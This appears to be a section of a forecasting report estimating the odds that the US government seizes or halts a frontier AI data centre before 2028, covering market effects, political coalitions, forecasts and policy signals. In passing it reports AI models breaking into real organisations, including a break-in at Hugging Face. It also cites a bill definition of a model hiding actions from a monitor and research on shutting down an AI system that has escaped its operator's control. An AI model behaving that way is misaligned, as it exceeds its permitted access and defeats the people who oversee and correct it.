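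Trump currently has little reason to order a seizure or halt. He increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has promised not to "stifle" the technology, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord does leave room for later laws or regulations, and a White House task force is studying the risks. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its work. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, took part in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, so Trump's advisers in an AI emergency would probably include someone who has already seen a DPA threat fail.

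## What a seizure or halt would do to politics and markets

No president has closed a frontier AI data centre, so the best evidence of what would follow is the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. The order did little visible damage to Anthropic's finances, but it gave customers, especially abroad, a reason to rely less on American AI.

### What the June order cost

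Customers lost two models that were expensive to run, but they could still use Anthropic's others. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic was including the two models in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra, so the shutdown ended a costly promotion early.

The company's accounts are consistent with the order having had only a small effect. The order came in the second quarter, when Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to spending on computing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth also slowed. Lost trust may have contributed to the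 slowdown, but these totals are too broad to show whether it did.

Some customers suffered much more. One of them, Legion, filed a federal complaint arguing that export rules do not cover models that customers use online, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Legion claimed that losing access threatened its existence. Closing a whole data centre could lead many more customers to sue.

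Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter of protest. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so removing the models hurts defenders as well as attackers.

But the industry was not united. According to media reports that Roytburg summarises, Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 and reported it to the White House, although Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic. Amazon also sells competing models, and it lost little from an order against two of Anthropic's. It would lose far more from an order closing New Carlisle, because it owns the chips that would sit idle there.

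The government gained a lot from the order and lost little. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). After the order, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. Officials who remember this may well try something similar again. The research firm Gartner also expects more such interventions, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

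### Reactions abroad

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank drew a lesson for business customers: "You can't rely on something that could be switched off."

The economist Clemens Fuest put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States, and DW reported calls to build more data centres and chip factories in the European Union. A Canadian province can own a data centre and its chips and still depend on an American company for the model. Hogg (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that Washington's "off switch" had become an investment risk for provinces betting on data centres.

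Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thinks this uncertainty gives open models a big advantage, because users can download them and run them on their own machines. Many of the best open models are Chinese. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Axios that no other country is close enough to the US in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider. Foreign customers would need years to build an alternative, so their anger would probably do little to stop a president from ordering a halt in 2027.

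### A 45-day halt at Abilene

Suppose the government closed the Abilene campus, with its 824 MW of computing equipment and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, for 45 days.

A recent deal in Memphis gives a rough rental price for AI computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That is about $41 million a day. The price covers capacity at both Colossus sites, which together hold more than a gigawatt, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* Anthropic can use all of Colossus 1, which has about 300 MW, but only part of Colossus 2.

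If the payment covered a gigawatt, the price would be about $41,000 per megawatt per day, and 45 days at Abilene would be worth $1.5 billion. If it covered only the 300 MW at Colossus 1, the price would be about $137,000, and the 45 days would be worth $5.1 billion. The higher figure is hard to believe, because at that rate Abilene would earn back its $31.2 billion capital cost in about nine months. A reasonable guess for the 45 days is $2 billion, or roughly $1.80 an hour for each H100-equivalent.

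Who loses that $2 billion depends on the contract between Oracle and OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Such a clause protects the chip owner if demand falls, but it may not help if the government has closed the site and the owner has nothing to deliver. The DPA would protect Oracle from a claim for damages, but it would not clearly oblige OpenAI to keep paying rent.

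Lenders would still expect to be paid during a halt. If debt covered 70% of Abilene's capital cost at 7% interest, the interest for 45 days would be about $190 million, which the owners could probably pay. The greater danger is that one missed payment could put a borrower in default on its other debts, a risk that Anthropic describes in its filing. These debts can be very large. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that was being divided among lenders. SpaceX and Anthropic can also each end their deal with 90 days' notice, so a worried customer with similar terms could leave soon after a halt.

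OpenAI could move some users' requests to other sites, but it might have to cut training to make room. A delayed model could cost more than the lost rent. Anthropic's revenue rose from a reported $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. At that average growth rate, falling half a quarter behind would have lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $4.6 billion. That is close to a worst case, since closing one site would rarely stop all of a developer's growth.

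The government might pay for very little of this. If it used the chips itself for 45 days, it would probably owe about $2 billion, the market rent. That is well above the $770 million capital cost for the period, spread over five years, because rent also covers running costs and profit. If the government only switched the site off, it might owe nothing, just as the owners of the wartime gold mines received nothing. Courts also rarely compensate owners for business lost because of a taking, so OpenAI would struggle to recover the cost of a late model in either case.

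### What investors have heard

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus includes about 94 pages of risk factors. According to Stanciuc, the company warns that export controls could return and that officials might enforce rules against it more strictly than against its rivals. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also says its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning of "material revenue losses", which concerns the February ban and the Pentagon's designation, not the June order.

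Anthropic's spending commitments make these warnings more serious. By November it had promised to spend $895.4 billion on compute, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If a long halt cut its sales, it would still have to pay many of those bills.

Investors do not seem very worried. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central forecast of a $1.1 trillion valuation after the June order. It gave more weight to very bad outcomes, then mostly reversed that when the order ended. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by November the company was aiming for $1.4 trillion. However, they were judging the risk that the government would issue another short-lived order against a model. A data centre closure would be new to them, and their first reaction could be much sharper.

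Insurance would probably pay for little of the loss. Standard American property policies exclude seizure by a government, and cover for lost business usually requires physical damage, which an order to switch off chips would not cause.

In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks the prospectus may have missed a risk. Two special shares control Anthropic but carry almost no claim on its profits, so a government that seized only those shares might gain control for far less than the company's market value. Porcaro acknowledges that the idea is legally untested, and the DPA contains no obvious power to take shares. Seizing the shares would also leave Amazon in possession of New Carlisle, so it would not meet this forecast's conditions unless the government took control of the chips as well.

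Even a successful seizure could destroy much of what the government wanted. jhallard stresses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a leading AI company depends heavily on knowledge that its staff have never written down. Staff who resigned would take that knowledge with them, so investors would watch for resignations as closely as for court rulings.

### Who would support a halt or a seizure

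AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. But wanting AI to slow down is very different from wanting the president to close a data centre, particularly one that runs a service people use every day.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. This scrutiny could make a seizure or halt order politically riskier for the administration, since officials would have to explain it under oath. It could also put pressure on the White House to act after an accident. Many Democrats want stronger controls on AI, but they would be reluctant to see President Trump use emergency powers against a company he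 dislikes.

Republicans are divided. Hegseth celebrated after the June order, posting that events had vindicated his break with Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked officials that week how to protect model weights from Chinese theft. But Representative Warren Davidson's bill to renew the DPA would narrow some of its powers.

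The table gives a rough judgement of how each group would react.

| Group | A halt over a dangerous model | A seizure for defence work |
|---|---|---|
| Voters worried about AI | Likely to support it after visible harm | Divided, since the AI would keep running |
| Democrats who favour AI safety laws | Support if the evidence is public and the order is narrow | Mostly opposed under Trump |
| Republicans focused on China | Opposed unless China has compromised the site | Likely to support it in a war |
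| Republicans who distrust regulation | Opposed | Opposed outside a war |
| Chip owners and lenders | Opposed | Less opposed if the government pays full rent |
| Rival developers | Tempted by the advantage but afraid of being next | Opposed, though some would want the contract |

A halt and a seizure would draw different coalitions because their aims are nearly opposite. People who want a halt think a system is too dangerous to run, and most of them would not be reassured if the Pentagon ran it. Supporters of a seizure would not want the system switched off, because they think it is too valuable to leave in private hands. The two groups might briefly agree on intervening if spies had broken into a site, the first to shut it down and the second to secure it.

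### How a crisis changes the costs

In ordinary times, the expected costs strongly deter a seizure or halt. A 1% fall in the value of a $1.4 trillion company would wipe out $14 billion, seven times the lost rent at Abilene, and a halt would probably frighten investors in other AI companies too. A president who sees American dominance in AI as part of his legacy would not want to cause that.

After a serious accident, much of this deterrent would disappear. AI shares would already have fallen, and investors might welcome a closure if it convinced them that the danger was under control. Voters who had only thought AI was moving too fast might demand action. The government would also lose less by closing a site that served Anthropic than it would have in February, because the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models by mid-June.

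However, public fear tends to fade, while the losses from a closure grow every day. Before the June order ended, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Hospitals, banks and federal agencies would ask for similar exceptions during a halt. If officials allowed more than a tenth of the site's compute to restart, the halt would no longer meet the strict criteria. A crisis would therefore raise the chance of an order more than the chance of a full closure lasting 31 days.

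## How to reach a probability

No published forecast seems to cover this exact question. The closest ones are about whether the government will take over an AI company, which could happen without an order to any data centre. They can still help check an estimate built up route by route.

### What forecasters expect

| Event | Deadline | Probability | How it differs from this question |
|---|---|---|---|
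| The government will "take control of any US AI company or project" (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 20% in autumn 2025, 23% by mid-2026 | Covers companies of any size and any legal basis |
| The government has taken "operational control of any private AI company or project" (Kalshi) | End of 2029 | 37% in March 2026, 40% in April | The same, with one more year |
| The government takes "functional control" of Anthropic (Manifold) | End of 2027 | 14% in spring 2026 | Leaves out a halt, and a seizure of New Carlisle that left Anthropic's managers in charge |
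| The government "assumes ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory (Manifold) | End of 2028 | 23% in 2025 | Cloud companies own most of the chips these laboratories use |
| OpenAI is "nationalized or have the Defense Production Act applied to it" (Manifold) | Mid-2030 | 32% in early 2025 | An ordinary priority order might count |
| A US policy requires "rapid shutdown mechanisms for large compute clusters" (Manifold) | 2028 | 37% in 2025 | Requires the means to halt a site, not an actual halt |

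The Kalshi figures come from PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI, which track prediction markets. If the risk were constant over time, Kalshi's 40% would imply about a 14% chance over 13 months, and the later Metaculus figure of 23%, from 111 forecasters, about 11%. Forecasters appear to see roughly a 12% chance that the government will take over some AI company or project by the start of 2028.

These numbers deserve only modest weight. Traders had exchanged only 419 Kalshi contracts when the price was 40%, and the Manifold market on Anthropic had four traders betting play money. Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is somewhat too high if they must wait until 2030 to collect. The Motley Fool's *Will Trump Nationalize SpaceX?* reports that the odds of SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, being nationalised by January 2027 fell from about 11% in August 2025 to 4% this summer. It calls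 such figures "just guesses".

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, prediction-market traders overrated the chance that the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) and underrated a milder tool, a supply-chain designation. Shortly before Defense Secretary Hegseth's February deadline, they put a 23% chance on the DPA being used against the company and 16% on the designation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the Department of War*. Hegseth announced the designation within days and never used the DPA. In March, Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) still gave a 13% chance that the government would use the DPA to compel Anthropic by July. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported a 28% chance that the designation would survive, and in September an appeals court upheld one of its two legal bases. This is only one dispute, so it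 can't show that traders are biased.

Traders also bet on how long the June order against Anthropic's models would last. In mid-June, Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) gave a 76% chance that Americans would have Fable 5 back by 1 July. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) recorded a 49% chance that the ban on foreign use would end by 30 June, the day it did end. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* reported that, while the model was still offline, traders saw only a 12% chance that Americans would be without it after 17 July, day 35 of the order. Traders evidently expected a federal order against a leading model to last weeks rather than months.

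### An expert panel and two scenarios

The most careful forecast comes from a 2025 workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming an American developer builds it by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that the government would lead the project, meaning it would decide when training starts and stops and acquire the finished model. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

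The panel's breakdown matters more here than its total, because coercion made up only about a fifth of that total. The panel gave 4% to nationalising a company midway through the work and 3% to legally compelling one, for example under Title I of the DPA. It gave 14% to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9% to a single willing contractor and 4% to a government laboratory. Participants thought the government would prefer less coercive methods that let it draw on private talent.

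Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, AGI being AI that can do most of what people can. He thought the government would work with AI companies much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He did not expect literal nationalisation, so the answer to this report's question could still be no even if he were right about all of this.

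*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), comes much closer. In the scenario's August 2027, the White House draws up a contingency plan to use the DPA to take data centres from trailing AI companies and give them to the leader, which would raise the leader's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. Officials also agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. In one of the two endings, the government combines the leading projects and centralises their compute. The planned transfer would probably count as a seizure if it lasted long enough, but the scenario gives no probability for it.

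### The four terms

The estimate below multiplies four probabilities for each of the five routes to an order:

1. The trigger occurs before 2028.
2. The government then orders the seizure or halt of a frontier data centre.
3. That order rests on the DPA or emergency powers.
4. It stays in force, with at least 90% of the compute seized or stopped, for more than 30 days.

All the inputs are judgements. The table gives a central value for each, with a low and a high value in brackets. The last row allows for an unlisted route.

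| Route | Trigger | Order | Legal basis | Over 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major war, especially over Taiwan | 3% (1–6) | 10% (3–25) | 90% (80–95) | 80% (60–90) | 0.22% (0.01–1.3) |
| Serious harm from an AI system | 15% (5–30) | 8% (2–20) | 60% (40–80) | 35% (15–60) | 0.25% (0.01–2.9) |
| A company's refusal | 50% (30–80) | 1% (0.3–3) | 70% (50–90) | 35% (20–60) | 0.12% (0.01–1.3) |
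| Theft or foreign control | 15% (5–30) | 2% (0.5–6) | 85% (70–95) | 30% (15–50) | 0.08% (0.003–0.9) |
| Electricity emergency | 2% (1–5) | 5% (1–10) | 10% (5–25) | 30% (10–50) | 0.003% (0–0.06) |
| Something else | | | | | 0.1% (0.02–0.5) |
| Total | | | | | 0.77% (0.05–6.9) |

The central estimate for serious harm, for example, is 0.15 × 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.35, or about 0.25%. The extreme totals are much less plausible than the central one because they require every judgement to be wrong in the same direction.

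**War.** The 3% chance of war includes a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, so it is higher than the 1% used earlier for mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War. Even then, an order is fairly unlikely, because most developers would probably sign a contract and the Pentagon could spread much of its work across many sites. The DPA fits a defence order well, though the government might rely on the Selective Service Act, which wouldn't count. Courts would probably uphold a large order with a documented military use, and the need for chips would last for months.

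**Serious harm.** AI models broke into several real organisations in 2026, but this trigger means far worse harm, such as a model disabling hospitals or a power grid. The White House only monitored the OpenAI break-in, and after a worse accident it could still ban the model without closing the site. Neither the DPA nor the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) clearly covers a danger that begins inside the United States, so officials might look for another legal basis. After visible damage, a halt would have a better than even chance of surviving in court, but it could easily end within 30 days. The June order ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had promised to search for weaknesses in its security, work with officials on later releases and report misuse, according to the law firm Steptoe.

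**Refusal.** Anthropic openly refused a major government demand once in 2026, so another refusal by some company in the next 13 months is about as likely as not. But the order that Hegseth threatened but never issued would not have seized a data centre. A president determined to close a site would probably cite the DPA or IEEPA, because procurement law and export controls don't normally allow that. The estimated chance that a closure lasts more than 30 days is 35%, slightly above the earlier estimate of 30% for a poorly supported order after a public quarrel, because a few of these orders would have a real defence purpose.

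**Theft or foreign control.** Foreign groups are already trying to copy American models, but officials would consider closing a site only after a serious intrusion. The operator would probably disconnect the site first, leaving little need for a government order. IEEPA suits a foreign threat, and courts would probably accept classified evidence of spying. But a closure would usually end within days unless someone had tampered with the hardware.

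**Electricity.** Few power shortages last for weeks, and even a long one might ease within 30 days. Officials would usually ration many customers before closing one campus. They would almost certainly use the Federal Power Act, and an order under it would meet only the loose criteria.

A president could also order a halt for a reason that would seem strange today. Few people would have predicted that Pentagon officials might consider using a defence-supply law to influence Nvidia's choice of chief executive.

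### Comparing the result with the record

The total of 0.77% is slightly below the base rate of about 1% in the record since 1952. Part of the gap exists because the criteria here are narrower than those used to count seizures in that record. The rest may come from treating the four terms as more independent than they are.

The agreement is only weak evidence that either number is right, because anyone choosing the inputs for a calculation like this already has a rough answer in mind and can easily pick inputs that produce it.

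The published forecasts provide a more independent check. If a fifth of takeovers were coercive, as the IAPS panel's breakdown suggests, a 12% chance of a takeover would imply a 2.4% chance of a coercive one. If about half of those cases involved seizing or halting a frontier data centre for more than 30 days under a qualifying law, the probability would be 1.2%. This estimate is very rough because the one-fifth share comes from a forecast about a different event, but it suggests that 0.77% is more likely to be too low than too high.

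### Vivid stories and linked terms

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely both a break in relations and a Soviet invasion of Poland were. The second group gave a higher probability because the extra detail made the event easier to imagine, even though a break with an invasion is less likely than a break for any reason.

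The DPA plan in *AI 2027* could have the same effect on a reader. It specifies the month, the law and who gets the chips, and each of those details can only lower its probability. The triggers in the table are broad for this reason. Listing routes can also inflate the total, because it seems reasonable to give each new route at least a small probability. A forecaster who added ten more routes at 0.1% each would more than double the estimate without any new evidence.

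The opposite mistake is to multiply many small probabilities as if they were independent. Multiplying works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 35% probability that a halt after an AI accident lasts more than 30 days is based mainly on the courts' likely response and the short June order. It does not fully account for the kind of president who would close a frontier data centre in the first place.

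Suppose the president is equally likely to be determined or reluctant to act. A determined president would order a halt after 14% of serious accidents, and 50% of those halts would last more than 30 days. For a reluctant president, the figures would be 2% and 20%. The chance of a long halt after a serious accident would then be 7% under a determined president and 0.4% under a reluctant one, which averages 3.7%. This is about a third higher than the 2.8% obtained by multiplying the averages in the table, 8% and 35%.

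Raising the estimates for the four non-war routes by a third brings the total from 0.77% to 0.92%. The war estimate needs little correction because its duration term is already 80%. The size of the correction is a guess, but its direction is almost certainly upward, because a president willing to issue such an order would also be more willing to defend it in court and renew it.

### Other criteria, deadlines and thresholds

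The loose criteria mainly raise the chance of an order that counts, because half of a site's compute is enough, as is an agreement made under threat. The order term rises from 10% to 20% for war, from 8% to 15% for serious harm, from 1% to 2% for a refusal and from 2% to 4% for theft. For electricity, the order term rises only from 5% to 6%, but the legal term rises from 10% to 90%. The other legal and duration terms rise by up to ten percentage points, and the allowance for something else rises to 0.25%.

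For the end of 2028, the trigger probabilities become 6% for war, 30% for serious harm, 75% for a refusal, 27% for theft and 4% for electricity, and the allowance for other causes doubles. The other terms stay the same. Keeping them the same may be slightly too cautious, because more capable models could make a president more willing to act.

If the threshold were one day instead of 30, each estimate of the chance that a seizure or halt lasts long enough would become 95%, because courts would rarely block an order within a day. The probability allowed for other scenarios would double in this case too.

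| Version | Simple product | With linked terms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, before 2028 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Strict, by the end of 2028 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Loose, before 2028 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Loose, by the end of 2028 | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Strict, before 2028, one day | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Almost any order would last a day, so the one-day figure needs no correction for the link between whether an order is issued and how long it lasts. The 30-day rule therefore cuts the probability to roughly half the one-day figure. It hardly affects the war route, but it removes almost two-thirds of the cases that follow an AI accident. The choice of criteria matters even more, mostly because a company might agree to stop before receiving an order.

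### The input that matters most

The most important input is the chance that the government would order a seizure or halt after serious harm from an AI system. Raising it from 2% to 20%, with every other input at its central value, raises the simple strict total from 0.6% to 1.1%. The second most important input is the chance that the government would order a seizure or halt in a war.

All five order terms depend partly on how willing this administration is to take over or close a site when it has milder tools. Setting them all to their low values gives a total of 0.3%, and setting them all to their high values gives 1.9%. Doing the same with the triggers gives a narrower range, from 0.4% to 1.4%. Studying how officials choose among their powers in a crisis would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the odds of a war or an AI accident.

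## Evidence that would change the estimate

The central estimate is about a 0.9% chance of a qualifying seizure or halt before 2028. News should move this estimate according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if a seizure or halt were coming, divided by its probability if none were. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### A worked example

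The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.9% equals odds of 0.9 to 99.1, or about 1 to 110. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

If the government published a plan for shutting down AI data centres, the estimate would rise from about 0.9% to about 2.7%. This assumes that such a plan would appear beforehand in 15% of the cases where a seizure or halt was coming, and in 5% of the cases where none was. The plan would therefore be three times as likely to appear if a seizure or halt was coming, which raises the odds from 1:110 to 3:110.

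A year without a published plan would change the estimate much less. On the same assumptions, the ratio would be 85 / 95, or 0.89, which lowers the estimate only from 0.9% to 0.8%. The 15% and 5% are guesses. If the 5% were 10% instead, the ratio for a published plan would be 1.5, which would raise the estimate only to about 1.3%.

### Contingency plans

Governments plan for many things that never happen, so a plan is weak evidence that officials intend to use it. For example, Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, divides the president's Defense Production Act (DPA) powers among the departments and requires them to prepare rules for emergencies and for ordinary times. The Energy Secretary is responsible for energy, and the Commerce Secretary for everything the order does not assign to someone else, which would include AI chips. The order mostly updated one that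 President Clinton had signed in 1994, although some commentators took it for a step towards martial law. An amendment that listed AI compute as a separate resource would be more informative than the order itself.

The presidential emergency action documents are harder to assess because they are secret. They are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials have kept ready for a president's signature since the Eisenhower administration. There is no public record of a president signing one. Records from the George W. Bush administration, which the Brennan Center for Justice published in 2022, indicate that at least one draft concerned section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets a president close wire facilities during a war or threat of war. A draft order for closing data centres could already exist, and outsiders might learn of it only when a president signed it.

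The closest thing to a public plan for an AI emergency is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes a draft update from December 2024 that grades incidents from white (insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives). The plan sets out how agencies would coordinate their response, but it gives no one a new power to close a computing site.

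Tucker and CBS News reported that the White House has kept some newer measures secret, including its framework for testing AI models. It has also taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline would help the two governments warn each other, but it would be weak evidence of whether either would shut down a data centre.

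Some evidence suggests that the government is not ready to seize or halt a frontier AI data centre. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper concludes that if companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts. A closure ordered by a judge would not count for this forecast.

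Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals cover who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it. A future plan that covered how would be stronger evidence for a seizure or halt. A plan that only lists which officials to call might have a likelihood ratio barely above 1. The ratio could be 5 or more for a plan that named particular sites, explained what to do about their generators and cited the Defense Production Act, because officials rarely work out such details for an option they don't take seriously.

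### Proposed shutdown powers

Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would fill part of the legal gap. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Under the House text, the Homeland Security Secretary could act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Another is a model hiding an action from a monitoring system outside a test, even if nobody was hurt.

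The bill sets no time limit on an order, so a shutdown could easily last more than 30 days. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill does not suspend the order in the meantime.

The bill covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only companies that offer such models to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill therefore probably would not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It also would not clearly apply to a dangerous training run, because developers do not offer models to customers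 while still training them.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it in January, in a Democratic House. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a veto of any AI bill that Congress passes (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate. This bill or a similar one has perhaps a one in ten chance of becoming law before 2028.

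On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different power, which would let the government block frontier training inside a company, as well as commercial releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a well-defined administrative process for this, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (essay quoted by Stanton).

That goes further than Anthropic's earlier proposals. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block the deployment of dangerous models. In October, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported on a draft bill that would let the government block a release if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are higher than those in Lieu's bill, but officials could act before the harm occurred. The draft would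 effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths or...* in Tom's Hardware.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay also proposes that developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days. That is longer than this forecast's 30-day threshold, but the developer could use its chips for other work during the wait.

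A new shutdown law would make a halt more likely but could lower the strict estimate. An order under Lieu's bill would depend on a cabinet secretary's finding, so it could meet the loose criteria but not the strict ones. Officials who might otherwise have stretched the DPA would have a better law to use. A company could also argue that Congress had specified how the government should shut down AI, much as the steelmakers argued in 1952 that Congress had specified how it should handle strikes.

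If half of the halts that would otherwise qualify after serious harm took place under the new law instead, the strict estimate would fall from 0.9% to about 0.75%. The loose estimate might rise from 2.4% to a little over 3% if the law raised the chance of an order after serious harm from 15% to 20% and its legal authority almost always counted under the loose criteria. A halt under Amodei's proposal, even one that closed Abilene for a year, would probably fail both sets of criteria, because blocking a training run through an ordinary administrative process is not a use of emergency powers.

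### The signals, ranked

The table gives rough ratios for events that could happen in the next few months, and what the strict estimate would become if only that event happened. The ratios for Taiwan and serious harm follow from the inputs to the central estimate, and the others are judgements. Some of these events would change the chance of a seizure or halt as well as being evidence about it, but the arithmetic is the same.

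| Signal | Ratio | New estimate | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president signs a qualifying order to seize or halt a frontier site, then withdraws it within 30 days | 15 | 12% | Federal Register, company filings, court records |
| China blockades or invades Taiwan | 9 | 8% | Statements from the Pentagon and Taiwan's defence ministry |
| A court upholds a DPA allocation of AI compute | 5 | 4% | Federal court records |
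| A company refuses a DPA priority order for compute or a model | 4 | 3.5% | Lawsuits and company statements |
| A military crisis over Taiwan stops short of a blockade | 3 | 2.7% | Military movements, shipping and insurance notices |
| An AI system causes serious harm | 3 | 2.7% | Company disclosures, federal cyber alerts |
| The government publishes a plan for shutting down AI data centres | 3 | 2.7% | White House and Homeland Security websites |
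| Congress renews the DPA and widens Title I to cover closing a facility | 2 | 1.8% | The new wording of section 101 |
| Congress creates a separate shutdown power | 0.8 | 0.7% | The text and status of H.R. 9917 and its successors |
| The government answers a serious AI accident without closing a site | 0.8 | 0.7% | Agency orders in the month after the accident |
| Congress renews the DPA but rules out closures under Title I | 0.7 | 0.6% | The new wording of section 101 |
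| The DPA lapses for most of 2027 | 0.6 | 0.5% | The year-end funding package |

A withdrawn order would be the strongest signal because the president would already have overcome most of the reasons not to act. The government may also act again after withdrawing an order, as the Interior Department did with offshore wind. It dropped its order against Empire Wind in May 2025, stopped Revolution Wind in August, then suspended both and three other projects in December. While an order against a data centre was still in force, the estimate would depend on whether the order would last, so the earlier odds of surviving in court, from 30% to 85%, would be a better starting point than the ratio.

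A court could uphold an order allocating compute only after the government had issued one, so the ratio of 5 covers both the order and the ruling. A ruling in California's lawsuit over the Sable pipeline would be weaker evidence of the same kind. The DPA order in that case did not concern AI, but a decision on how far the allocation power reaches could raise or lower the estimate by perhaps a fifth.

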